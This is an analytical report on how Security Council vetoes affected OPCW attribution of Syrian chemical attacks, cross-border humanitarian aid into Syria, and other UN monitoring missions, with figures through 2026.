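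Critics could still ask why so many people collapsed before they could escape a gas with a strong smell. This may be because a cylinder emptying quickly into an enclosed building could produce a much higher concentration than the chlorine attacks in the open. A staged attack is harder to explain, because somebody would have had to kill or collect dozens of people, arrange their bodies in the building and create the chemical traces. Henderson's assessment of the cylinders did not explain how this could have been done. The IIT's conclusion is therefore more probable.

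Nobody can now re-examine the cylinders to settle the engineering dispute. In 2021 the Syrian government told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them at a former chemical weapons site, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Syria did not reply to three letters asking for more information about the damage to the site.

Russia had argued since 2017 that investigators needed to visit the scene. OPCW inspectors visited the scene at Douma with security assurances from Russia and Syria, but Russia still rejected their conclusion.

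### No subpoenas and no sanctions

The IIT could work without the Security Council's consent, but like the Mechanism it could not force anyone to provide evidence. The Convention requires member states to cooperate with the OPCW, but the Assad government refused to let the team into the country and ignored its requests for information.

A member of the IIT entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, two months after Assad fled. The new authorities promised full access and later handed over documents about Kafr Zeita. By then the investigation was almost finished, and security and logistical problems kept the team from visiting the town. The investigators decided they would have found little there after so many years of damage. The IIT therefore issued all five reports without visiting the scene of an attack.

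The OPCW could not impose economic sanctions or order the arrest of anyone its investigators identified. Guterres passed the first report to the Security Council in April 2020, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 April 2020 from the Secretary-General* (2020) shows. But only the Council could order binding sanctions, and Russia could veto them, as it had in February 2017.

Member states could act within the OPCW. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons and facilities connected with the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, so in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. It was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997, according to *States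 Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Syria Direct reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*. As in 2018, the sponsors had a large majority of the votes cast but would have fallen short of two-thirds if abstentions had counted as votes cast. The delegation of the Russian Federation (2022) called the vote "truly a black day" for the organisation.

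Syria lost little by the suspension. It remained a member, bound by all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. The Assad government did not become more cooperative. In November 2023 the Conference voted to curb exports of chemicals to Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Watchdog Votes to Curb Chemical Exports to Syria*. This was the closest the organisation came to sanctions, and member states had to apply the restrictions.

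The suspension was to last until the Director-General confirmed that Syria had taken all the steps demanded in 2020. After Assad fell, most members wanted to lift it sooner. In November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights based on Syria's progress. The Conference stated in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this set no precedent.

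The Executive Council restored Syria's institutional rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open. The members in effect rewarded the new government for cooperating rather than for meeting the original condition.

### Files for future trials

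Before the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed, states had already created one investigative body for Syria outside the Security Council. On 21 December 2016, sixteen days after Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution calling for a truce in Aleppo, the UN General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM). Members have no veto in the Assembly, but Russia objected that the majority had exceeded its powers.

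The IIIM collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Syria, including crimes unrelated to chemical weapons. It prepares files that prosecutors could use to prove an individual's guilt in national or international courts with jurisdiction, but it cannot prosecute or try anyone itself. Its work overlaps only partly with that of the IIT, which tries to establish who carried out particular chemical attacks and publishes its conclusions.

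The June 2018 decision required the OPCW to preserve its information and provide it to the IIIM. The IIT says it compiles its records with that use in mind. The OPCW must still protect confidential material, and it may share details that identify a witness only to the extent that the witness has agreed. A court would have to weigh the evidence for itself, since "reasonable grounds" would not be enough to convict.

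## What did the interruption cost, and what has been found since Assad fell?

### Seven months, nineteen or twenty-nine

The Mechanism closed on 17 November 2017, and the length of the interruption depends on which later event is taken as its end. The OPCW's member states voted to take over attribution just over seven months later. The IIT began work about 19 months after the closure and published its first report after almost 29 months, but that report covered attacks from March 2017, before the Mechanism closed. The first finding on an attack committed after the closure, at Saraqib, came in April 2021, after about 41 months.

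Attribution also slowed. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun less than seven months after the attack, while the IIT's findings came three years after the attacks on Ltamenah, slightly more than three after Saraqib and almost five after Douma. The Mechanism assigned responsibility for six attacks in its 27 months, and the IIT took more than six years to do so for seven. But Khan Shaykhun was an urgent case, and the Mechanism did not report on the 2014 chlorine attacks until 2016.

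The vetoes explain only part of this. The Fact-Finding Mission did not finish its report on Douma until March 2019, so even if the Mechanism had survived, it could have started on the case only about three months before the IIT began work. But the IIT did not open the Douma case until January 2021. It first had to hire staff, settle its procedures and choose among old cases, so an existing body could probably have moved faster.

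The longest wait was for Kafr Zeita, where a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on 1 October 2016. The IIT published its report on 21 January 2026, nine years and almost four months later. The Mechanism was still open for the first thirteen months. For the next nineteen months, no team worked on attribution. The IIT then existed for almost five years before it took up the case in March 2024, and its inquiry lasted until December 2025, according to the OPCW. The interruption therefore accounts for about a sixth of the delay. The delay also weakened the evidence, because memories had faded and the site had been damaged over the years.

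In March 2026 the OPCW was preparing a fact-finding report on five other allegations, which covered 16 incidents. It had also asked the new Syrian authorities for help with the unresolved cases on a list the IIT drew up in June 2019.

### Did the gap encourage attacks?

Syrian forces used chemical weapons in Saraqib eleven weeks after the Mechanism closed and in Douma less than five months after it closed, both before the vote in The Hague. Human Rights Watch (2018) thought the government had probably also used them in Ghouta in January and February 2018. Commanders who knew that no official body would identify their units had one less reason not to use chemical weapons.

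But the government had also used chemical weapons while the Mechanism existed. The attack on Kafr Zeita came less than two months after the Mechanism first blamed Syrian forces for dropping chlorine from helicopters. The sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun came a few months after the Council unanimously renewed the Mechanism's mandate, although it was still rebuilding its staff at the time.

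Schneider and Lütkefend (2019), in *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks and accepted 336, each supported by at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. They attributed about 98 per cent of the accepted attacks to the government and the rest to ISIL. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, report that by May 2020 they had accepted 349 attacks out of 519 reports. These totals depend on what counts as one attack. They suggest treating chemical munitions that land within a kilometre and two hours of each other as a single incident.

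The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group that interviews witnesses, has a lower total of 222 attacks, 217 by the government and five by ISIL. The Syrian Coalition, an opposition body, quotes the network's figure of 59 government attacks in 2014. The network usually sorts attacks by the Security Council resolutions that preceded them, which is more useful here than a count by year. Its *The Syrian regime launched 216 chemical attacks including 183 additional attacks* covers the period to August 2018, and an earlier count by the network lists four attacks after the Russian veto. *The Syrian people have suffered the most* continues the series to November 2019. The differences between these totals give the number of government attacks in each period.

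| Period | Government attacks | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 to resolution 2118 (27 Sept 2013) | 33 | 3.6 |
| To resolution 2209, on chlorine (6 Mar 2015) | 69 | 4.0 |
| To the Mechanism's creation (7 Aug 2015) | 56 | 11.1 |
| While the Mechanism existed (to 17 Nov 2017) | 52 | 1.9 |
| To 21 August 2018 | 6 | 0.7 |
| To November 2019 | 1 | Under 0.1 |

The figure of six assumes that two attacks the group added to its count by August 2018 took place after the veto. One was presumably the Douma attack.

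On these numbers, attacks became rarer after the Council created the Mechanism and rarer still after Russia ended it. If fear of the Mechanism had been the main restraint on the government, attacks should have increased after the Mechanism closed.

The fall in chemical attacks in 2015 is also weak evidence that the Mechanism deterred anyone. Attacks had been unusually frequent in the months before the fall because the government was using chlorine heavily in the fighting over Idlib province. Russian aircraft then joined the war in September 2015, which gave the government another way to bomb opposition towns.

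The attacks almost stopped after the Douma attack, more than a year before the IIT began work, so the return of attribution cannot explain the decline. The Western air strikes a week after the attack might explain it, as might the government's capture of Douma, the last opposition-held town outside Damascus. Schneider and Lütkefend describe chemical weapons as one part of a campaign, along with sieges and barrel bombs, to punish people in opposition areas. They wanted Western governments to target the military units responsible, starting with the helicopter fleet. If they are right, the number of attacks depended much more on the course of the sieges and the risk of air strikes than on whether investigators were writing reports.

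The counts have other limits. Both rely heavily on medics, rescuers and activists in opposition areas, whose evidence Russia distrusts. The German foreign ministry helped pay for the Berlin study. Documentation improved as the war went on, so poor reporting is unlikely to explain the decline, but six attacks in nine months are too few for a firm comparison. The counts also give a chlorine grenade that injured nobody the same weight as the Khan Shaykhun attack, and they cannot include attacks that a commander considered but decided against.

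The period from 2015 to 2017 was also not a fair test of what attribution could do, because Russia vetoed the sanctions that should have followed the Mechanism's first findings. The Syrian government therefore learned that it could be blamed without the Council punishing it. The record does not show that the gap caused extra attacks or that the Mechanism prevented any. The gap more clearly delayed findings, and evidence deteriorated in the meantime.

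### What inspectors have found since 2025

Assad fled in December 2024, and the OPCW began sending teams to suspected chemical weapons sites in March 2025. On 23 October 2025 it re-established a continuous presence in Syria, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025). Besides the declared locations, the organisation had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved.

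The new government had promised to cooperate but was slow to do so at first. In November 2025 the OPCW was still waiting to interview people it had named from the old programme, and had received only a few pages of the documents it had requested. The authorities told the organisation they did not know what their predecessors had left undeclared. Its inspectors had meanwhile collected more than 6,000 documents from the places they visited.

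The Syrian authorities handed over much more material in 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records 34 sealed boxes of documents in January and three more in March, and those three alone held over 7,500 pages. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria's representative told the Security Council in June that his government had provided more than 60,000 pages and arranged 32 visits to suspected sites.

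The inspectors also found physical evidence. In September 2025 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that samples from one site contained signs of nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*. Separately, inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels. Laboratories detected a chemical warfare agent in the samples from August 2025 and another in those from January 2026.

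The largest discovery came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. In June, Syria declared another production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

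Even with access, the inspectors did not always reach the evidence in time. In January 2026 they learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. On 17 March OPCW staff left Syria because of the security situation in the region, and the teams did not return to the field until around the beginning of May. Syria's ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, later said that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the visits completely.

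In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Russia and the United States both welcomed the decision, although they still disagreed about almost everything the organisation had done in Syria under Assad.

Destruction began the next month with the 42 aerial bombs, after inspectors checked that the stored items matched the new declaration. Nakamitsu told the UN Security Council on 3 September that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. In late November the Syrian state news agency announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

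Progress on the questions about Syria's original declaration has been slower. The OPCW had 19 open in November 2025 and still had 19 ten months later, after the discoveries, the new declarations and the first destruction. Establishing how many bombs were made and what happened to all of them is harder than finding some of them.

### What the discoveries confirm

The OPCW had said since 2014 that it could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, and it was right. Former members of the weapons programme have now told inspectors more about what the Assad government concealed, and the sites contained items that the government should have declared in 2013.

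The munitions also support some of the findings on attacks. Nakamitsu said in June that the bombs were of the same type as those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013, according to the United Nations' *UN / Syria Chemical Weapons*. The Mechanism had identified the Khan Shaykhun bomb from photographs, without visiting the crater. The new finds make that identification more credible by showing that undeclared bombs of this type were still in Syria. They do not show who dropped the one at Khan Shaykhun, and the bombs destroyed in August were empty, so they could not provide a chemical match with the sarin.

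Russia has not changed its view. In June its delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame for what it had found. In September he argued that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of Syria during the war and that the OPCW had produced no clear, verifiable evidence linking the finds to the former government. China's representative wanted the Council to close the matter so that Syria could spend its resources on reconstruction.

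The point about territory matters because finding a munition in an abandoned depot does not prove who owned it. But armed groups had little use for aerial bombs, and ISIL, which did make and use sulfur mustard, fired it in shells. It would also be hard to attribute a production plant and thousands of pages of documents at such sites to insurgents. Russia has a stronger case in asking for the evidence itself. The OPCW had not yet published the documents or a full analysis of them, so outsiders could not check much of its account.

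Evidence from Syria's new government also calls for caution. Its president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, once led the Nusrah Front, which controlled Khan Shaykhun at the time of the attack, and his government stands to benefit from evidence against Assad. The OPCW therefore needs to take its own samples, record where each document came from and check what Syrian officials tell it. It sends samples to laboratories it has designated, which is a better safeguard than relying on a government's word.

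Russia also objected to an October 2025 decision that lets Syria, in exceptional cases, destroy chemical weapons quickly where they are found, calling it a dangerous precedent. Quick destruction makes sense for unstable munitions that somebody might steal, and the disappearance of the 75 cylinders shows that material can go missing. But quick destruction could also eliminate evidence of past chemical attacks, which the OPCW says any such plan must preserve.

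Olabi told the Council in September that Syria was preparing its first hearing on the use of chemical weapons. Some of the evidence may come from interviews and samples that investigators collected while Assad's government was keeping them out.

Inspectors gained access to the sites because Assad's enemies overthrew him, not because of any voting rule. Resolution 2118 had required Syria to admit inspectors everywhere since 2013, but the IIT could not enter the country until he fell. The rules did matter afterwards, because the OPCW's tasks had no end date and its inspectors could therefore resume work without a new mandate from the Security Council.

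## How did vetoes narrow and then end the authorisation for cross-border aid?

Unlike the OPCW's tasks in Syria, the UN's authority to bring aid into opposition areas without the government's consent had an end date. Between 2019 and 2023 Russia vetoed five drafts that would have renewed it. The Security Council agreed on narrower terms after the first four vetoes, but it did not agree on a renewal after the fifth, and the authorisation ended. Aid continued because Syria then consented to the UN's use of the border crossings.

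### What the Council authorised in 2014

In early 2014 the Syrian government refused to consent to cross-border aid despite a Security Council resolution demanding access, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2014). On 14 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2165 (United Nations, *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)*).

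The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2165 (2014)* authorised UN agencies and their partners to deliver aid into Syria through four border crossings: Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa from Türkiye, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq and Al-Ramtha from Jordan (paragraph 2). The agencies had to notify the Syrian government but did not need its permission. The resolution also set up a UN team in the neighbouring countries to monitor the loading of trucks and any later customs inspection, to confirm that the cargo was humanitarian (paragraph 3).

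Paragraph 5 set these two decisions to expire after 180 days. The rest of the resolution, including an order to all Syrian parties to let aid through and a request for regular reports, had no end date.

### Did the UN need the Council's permission?

Russia treated the resolution as a temporary exception to a rule that aid requires the receiving state's consent. At the UN Security Council's *8697th meeting* (2019), Nebenzia based that rule on Article 70 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and on General Assembly resolution 46/182, which sets out principles for UN relief. He accepted that in 2014 there had been no other way to reach areas outside government control. On this view, only the Council could override a refusal by Damascus, and the consent rule would apply again when the Council stopped doing so.

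The opposing view is that impartial aid never needed the Council's approval. The Protocol that Nebenzia cited covers international armed conflicts, while the war in Syria was mainly internal. For internal wars, Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions allows an impartial humanitarian body to offer its services to the parties, including armed groups. On this view, an agency driving from Türkiye into opposition territory would need the agreement of Türkiye and of the group in control, but not of the Syrian government, which had lost the area.

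Article 3 gives agencies a right to offer help but does not specify whose agreement they need to deliver it, so it does not settle the matter. A more cautious version of the argument is that the government must consent but may not refuse arbitrarily. In the preamble to resolution 2165, the Council noted the Secretary-General's view that arbitrarily withholding consent for the crossings violated international humanitarian law. But even if Syria broke the law by refusing, that would not automatically allow the UN to enter without consent, and no court had ruled on whether the refusals were arbitrary.

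The UN took a cautious position when the authorisation lapsed in July 2023 and stopped using Bab al-Hawa until it had an agreement with Damascus. UN agencies also worked in government-held Syria, which gave them a practical reason to avoid defying the government. Floriane Borel of Human Rights Watch argued after the last veto that the Council "should not be entrusted with decisions about humanitarian assistance", according to Al-Monitor (2023). But UN agencies would not cross the border without either the Council's authority or Syria's consent, so taking the decision away from the Council would have left it with Assad.

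### From four crossings to one

The Council renewed the authorisation unanimously three times before Russia and China began to abstain in December 2017. Two years later, they vetoed a renewal for the first time. No member voted against any of the texts adopted. The table uses Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) for the renewals up to 2020 and UN records for the later ones.

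| Adopted | Resolution | Crossings | Length | Drafts vetoed beforehand | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2014 | 2165 | Four | 180 days | None | None |
| Dec 2014 | 2191 | Four | 12 months | None | None |
| Dec 2015 | 2258 | Four | 12 months | None | None |
| Dec 2016 | 2332 | Four | 12 months | None | None |
| Dec 2017 | 2393 | Four | 12 months | None | Bolivia, China, Russia |
| Dec 2018 | 2449 | Four | 12 months | None | China, Russia |
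| 10 Jan 2020 | 2504 | Bab al-Salam, Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 20 Dec 2019 | China, Russia, UK, US |
| 11 July 2020 | 2533 | Bab al-Hawa | 12 months | 7 and 10 July 2020 | China, Dominican Republic, Russia |
| 9 July 2021 | 2585 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months, then 6 more after a report | None | None |
| 12 July 2022 | 2642 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | 8 July 2022 | France, UK, US |
| 9 Jan 2023 | 2672 | Bab al-Hawa | 6 months | None | None |
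| Nothing adopted | – | – | – | 11 July 2023 | – |

In December 2019 Belgium, Germany and Kuwait proposed keeping three crossings. They were ready to drop Al-Ramtha, which the UN had not used since July 2018, and reconsider it after six months. Nebenzia wanted to close Al Yarubiyah as well, saying that the government had regained most of the country and that deliveries from Iraq were insignificant. France replied that 40 per cent of the medicine for humanitarian work in the north-east came through that crossing. Both could be right, since a few trucks can carry a lot of medicine, but France's figure is a better guide to what closing the crossing would do.

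Russia and China vetoed the draft, and a Russian alternative failed with five votes in favour, six against and four abstentions. On 10 January 2020, hours before the authorisation was due to expire, the Council renewed it for only the two Turkish crossings. The German ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, said that 1.4 million people in the north-east would wake up not knowing whether they would get the medical aid they needed, according to UN News' *Security Council beats midnight deadline, renews Syria cross-border aid in contentious vote*.

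At the start of the next round, Russia told members that it wanted to close Bab al-Salam too. In one week of July 2020, Russia and China vetoed two drafts that would have kept both Turkish crossings open, and two Russian drafts failed with four votes each. The authorisation lapsed overnight, and on 11 July the Council renewed it for Bab al-Hawa alone. The United Nations' *After Several Failed Attempts, Security Council Authorizes One-Year Extension of Mechanism* (2020) reports that aid was still passing through Bab al-Salam the day before.

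| Round | Sponsors' vetoed drafts | Russian drafts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 – Jan 2020 | Three crossings, up to 12 months | Two crossings, 6 months | Two crossings, 6 months |
| July 2020 | Two crossings, first for 12 months and then for 6 | One crossing, first for 6 months and then for 12 | One crossing, 12 months |
| July 2022 | One crossing, 12 months | One crossing, 6 months | One crossing, 6 months |
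| July 2023 | One crossing, 9 months | One crossing, 6 months | No authorisation |

In each of the three rounds that ended in a renewal, the Council adopted the number of crossings and the length of renewal in Russia's latest draft, although none of Russia's drafts had received more than five votes. The majority gave way because it would otherwise have lost every crossing. An American diplomat said in 2022 that his government had not blocked a six-month term because aid workers considered it "better than nothing".

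Russia did not get everything it asked for in July 2020. It gave up its demand for a six-month term, and Council members voted down its amendments on sanctions and on aid from government-held areas, the latter by a single vote. But Russia told the Council that month that it wanted to close the crossings gradually and phase out the whole arrangement, and by then three of the four were closed.

### Aid across the front lines

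Russia and China wanted to replace cross-border aid with "cross-line" aid, which travels from government-held territory across the front lines inside Syria. China argued that this would respect Syria's sovereignty and that aid agencies should coordinate with the government to keep supplies from terrorist groups. Nebenzia complained in 2019 that militants controlled distribution and kept out UN staff, and that as a result a significant part of the aid did not serve its purpose.

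Western governments answered that Assad used aid as a weapon. The American ambassador, Kelly Craft, said Assad had starved his own people for years to force them to submit. Sending all aid through Damascus would have given him control over supplies to areas he was trying to recapture.

In July 2021 the United States and Russia agreed to extend the authorisation for Bab al-Hawa for six months and then for another six, "subject to the issuance" of a report by the Secretary-General on transparency and cross-line progress. Security Council Report's *August 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021) reports that some members thought the second period would follow automatically once the report came out, others that it depended on the report's contents, and others that it depended on actual progress. Nebenzia said that "six plus six is twelve" but insisted that the second half was conditional. The crossing stayed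 open for the full year.

Cross-line aid, delivered to the north-west from inside Syria, remained small. Guterres told the Council in June 2021 that it could never replace cross-border aid at the levels of the time. In July 2022 a Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyanskiy, complained that the Council had been unable to establish cross-line deliveries, according to the United Nations' meeting account, *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Brazil's ambassador said at the same meeting that cross-line relief could not yet match the scale of cross-border aid, which was helping 4.1 million people. Syria approved two cross-line routes in August 2023, but in July 2024 the Logistics Cluster (2024), which coordinates transport for aid agencies, was still on standby for a convoy.

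Both sides in the war could obstruct the cross-line convoys, and China blamed the groups that controlled the north-west. But making cross-line progress a condition for cross-border aid suited Russia, because the convoys needed the cooperation of the Syrian government, which wanted the border crossing closed. Russia could then cite the lack of convoys as a reason to close it.

### Six-month terms and the last veto

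In July 2022 Ireland and Norway proposed renewing the authorisation for aid through the Bab al-Hawa crossing for twelve months, unless the Council decided otherwise after six. Under those terms Russia could not have ended the authorisation on its own in January, and it vetoed the draft. The United Nations' *Security Council Renews Cross-Border Aid Operations into Syria's North-West for Six Months* (2022) shows that the text adopted four days later required another resolution for a second six months. Russia could veto that resolution.

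The authorisation had lapsed for two days by then, but aid stopped for longer. The first UN convoy after the renewal, with 14 trucks, did not cross until 28 July, according to Al-Monitor (2022). The Council unanimously approved the second six months in January 2023. The United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2672 (2023), Security Council Renews Cross-Border Aid Operations* (2023) gives the new end date as 10 July.

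On 6 February a severe earthquake struck northern Syria and southern Türkiye. A week later Syria opened Bab al-Salam and another crossing, Al Ra'ee, to UN aid for three months, and in May it extended the permission by another three. The permission probably weakened the Council's majority in the next round, because Russia could now argue that aid would reach the north-west without a resolution. Nebenzia made this argument in July, pointing out that the two crossings were working.

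Brazil and Switzerland first proposed keeping Bab al-Hawa open for another twelve months. Russia offered six and wanted a special report on the effects of sanctions. According to Security Council Report, the elected members settled on nine months as a compromise. The United Arab Emirates relayed another compromise, proposed by Russia and Syria, that would keep the crossing open for six months and then for three more if Damascus agreed in writing. Brazil and Switzerland left it out of their draft because they thought most members would reject it.

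The members voted on 11 July, after the authorisation had expired. Russia vetoed the nine-month draft. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's six-month draft, while France, Britain and the United States voted against it and all ten elected members abstained. Nebenzia accused the sponsors of wanting to provoke a veto and blame Russia for ending the arrangement, according to the United Nations' account of the vote, *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. He had also ruled out a technical rollover, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by PBS.

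Negotiations had continued after earlier vetoes, but this time Russia showed no interest in another draft. Western governments rejected Russia's six-month draft because it would have expired in the middle of winter, when needs are greatest. Yet Syria's offer two days later also ran for six months, and it left the decision with Assad. Accepting Russia's draft would have kept the Council's authority and its monitors in place until January, but it would probably have led to the same confrontation then, with more people in need of heating and shelter.

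### Aid by consent

On 13 July Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, offered the UN the use of Bab al-Hawa for six months "in full cooperation and coordination" with his government. Syria required that the UN not communicate with groups designated as terrorist, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise distribution. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, accepted that Syria's permission could be a lawful basis for the work. It objected to both conditions because aid workers had to deal with whoever controlled the area and neither organisation had staff there.

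The UN's humanitarian chief, Martin Griffiths, negotiated for three weeks. According to Security Council Report, he wrote in the subsequent exchange of letters that the UN might need to engage with different actors in the north-west and that the two organisations' involvement "may be explored when circumstances permit". Sabbagh did not withdraw the conditions, but he extended the permission for the other two crossings. On 8 August, in the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2023), Guterres welcomed the understanding and said that it safeguarded the UN's operational independence.

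Trucks did not return to Bab al-Hawa until 19 September, ten weeks after the authorisation lapsed. A convoy of 17 crossed that day, according to OCHA (2023). Until then, the UN distributed supplies stored inside Syria and used the other two crossings, where the roads were longer and poorer. Kurdistan24's *Strategic border crossing reopens allowing UN aid to reach rebel-held northwest Syria* reported that the UN sent 195 trucks in August, compared with an average of about 630 a month in 2022.

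The Council's monitoring team also lost its mandate at Bab al-Hawa. Griffiths proposed keeping a version of it, and by mid-2024 a new inspection unit under OCHA was supporting the deliveries. Russia claimed that the Council's duty to receive reports on humanitarian access had lapsed as well. Other members disagreed. The text of resolution 2165 supports them, because only the paragraphs on the crossings and the monitors had an end date.

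Truck numbers had been falling before the last veto. The Logistics Cluster (2023) counted 12,082 trucks in 2020, 9,567 in 2021 and 7,566 in 2022. The total peaked in 2020, the year the Council closed three of the four crossings, so the closures did not reduce it, although they cut off the direct route to the north-east. The average fell to around 400 a month in 2023, the lowest since 2018, according to Enab Baladi's *Six-month extension of aid entry via Bab al-Hawa crossing* (2024). Only 807 trucks crossed in 2024.

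The veto cannot explain most of that fall. Syria renewed its consent in January and July 2024, and the UN could use three crossings where the Council had authorised one. A lack of money was a more serious limit. By late July 2024 donors had provided 21 per cent of the year's appeal for Syria, according to OCHA's *North-West Syria* (2024). But the move from Council authorisation to Syrian consent may have made matters worse. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, warned that a six-month agreement would make it harder to hire staff and buy supplies (IRC, 2023).

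The numbers of people served are harder to compare. Before the last veto, the United States said the operation helped 2.7 million people a month. OCHA later put the average over the whole operation at 1.25 million people a year, and the monthly average for 2025 at about 399,000. In 2019, Nebenzia disputed other members' figure of four million, saying that one million people received cross-border aid. His figure is closer to OCHA's later average, but the operation's size varied greatly from year to year, so that average does not show how many people depended on the aid in 2019.

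After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let the operation continue. Trucks were still crossing on 31 December, when 21 of them took food for 175,000 people into Idlib, and OCHA said the route was running "without impediments", according to UN News' *Aid trucks deliver food to northwest Syria* (2024). Deliveries rose to 3,465 trucks in 2025, and the UN closed the operation on 31 December 2025. Its spokesman said in UN News' *UN winds down Türkiye-Syria aid route, after more than 65,000 lifesaving journeys* (2026) that border crossings had reopened to commercial traffic and supplies could now take ordinary routes. In total, 58,955 trucks had crossed under the Council's authority and 6,124 with Syrian consent, according to OCHA's *Syrian Arab Republic*.

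## How often have vetoes ended other monitoring bodies?

Going by the UN's list of vetoes, permanent members blocked fifteen drafts between 1999 and 2025 that would have extended an existing body or authorisation. Nine of them concerned Syria. Each of the other six concerned a different body: UN missions in Macedonia, Bosnia and Georgia, and the panels of experts that monitored sanctions on Yemen, Mali and North Korea. Four of these bodies closed. The Bosnia mission and the Yemen panel survived because the Council quickly agreed on another text. (For Yemen this took only hours. In February 2018 Russia vetoed a British draft that criticised Iran, and the Council then renewed the panel with a text that did not.)

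| Body | Veto | For–against–abstaining | Alleged or admitted motive | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive force, Macedonia | China, 25 Feb 1999 | 13–1–1 | Punish Macedonia for recognising Taiwan | Closed; other organisations already had staff there |
| Police mission, Bosnia | United States, 30 June 2002 | 13–1–1 | Win immunity from the International Criminal Court (admitted) | Continued until an EU mission took over |
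| Observer mission, Georgia | Russia, 15 June 2009 | 10–1–4 | Remove witnesses to Russian troop movements | Closed; EU observers could not enter Abkhazia |
| Sanctions panel, Mali | Russia, 30 Aug 2023 | 13–1–1 | Hide the conduct of Wagner mercenaries | Closed, with no successor |
| Sanctions panel, North Korea | Russia, 28 Mar 2024 | 13–1–1 | Hide Russia's arms trade with North Korea | Closed; eleven states formed their own team |

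### Macedonia and Bosnia

The UN had kept soldiers in Macedonia since 1992 to deter attacks and stop the Yugoslav wars from spreading there. By early 1999 the force had 1,050 troops and sixteen posts and patrol bases along the borders, and it also watched for arms smuggling linked to the conflict in neighbouring Kosovo. The Secretary-General recommended extending the mission for another six months. China's representative responded that the country had been stable for years, that the force had met its original goals, and that Africa needed the money more, according to the UN's *Draft Resolution Supported by 13 Members; China Votes Against; Russian Federation Abstains* (1999).

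Macedonia's ambassador, Naste Calovski, blamed "bilateral considerations" for China's veto. Winfield (1999) wrote more directly in *China Vetoes*, an Associated Press report, that China had struck back at Macedonia for establishing relations with Taiwan, which it had done only the month before. China's stated reasons do not explain why it disregarded the Secretary-General's warning about Kosovo. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia less than four weeks later. The remaining UN presence took the name UN Skopje (UN, 1999), but its mandate had ended. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the European Commission and NATO already had monitors or troops in the country, so some monitoring continued.

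The United States cast its 2002 veto over the International Criminal Court, not over the work of the Bosnia mission, which monitored and advised the local police. The court's jurisdiction was to begin the next day, and the American ambassador, John Negroponte, said his government would not expose its peacekeepers to "politicized prosecutions". France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, replied that the United States could simply withdraw its 46 police officers (UN, 2002).

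That evening the Council extended the mission for three days, and then until 15 July, according to UN News' *Security Council extends UN mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina until 15 July* (2002). On 12 July it adopted resolution 1422, which asked the Court not to pursue peacekeepers from non-member states for a year. It also renewed the mission until the end of 2002, after which the European Union took over the police work as planned. The United States had won a concession from the other members by threatening a mission that they wanted to keep and that the United States itself supported.

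### Georgia and Mali

In Georgia and Mali, critics accused Russia of closing a body that was reporting on Russians.

UN observers had monitored the ceasefire between Georgia and the breakaway region of Abkhazia since 1994. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, another breakaway region, as independent states. The Western draft of June 2009 would have kept the observers for only two more weeks while members negotiated a new mandate. Churkin objected because the draft mentioned resolution 1808, in which the Council had affirmed Georgia's territorial integrity. He said Russia would accept a one-month extension without that reference.

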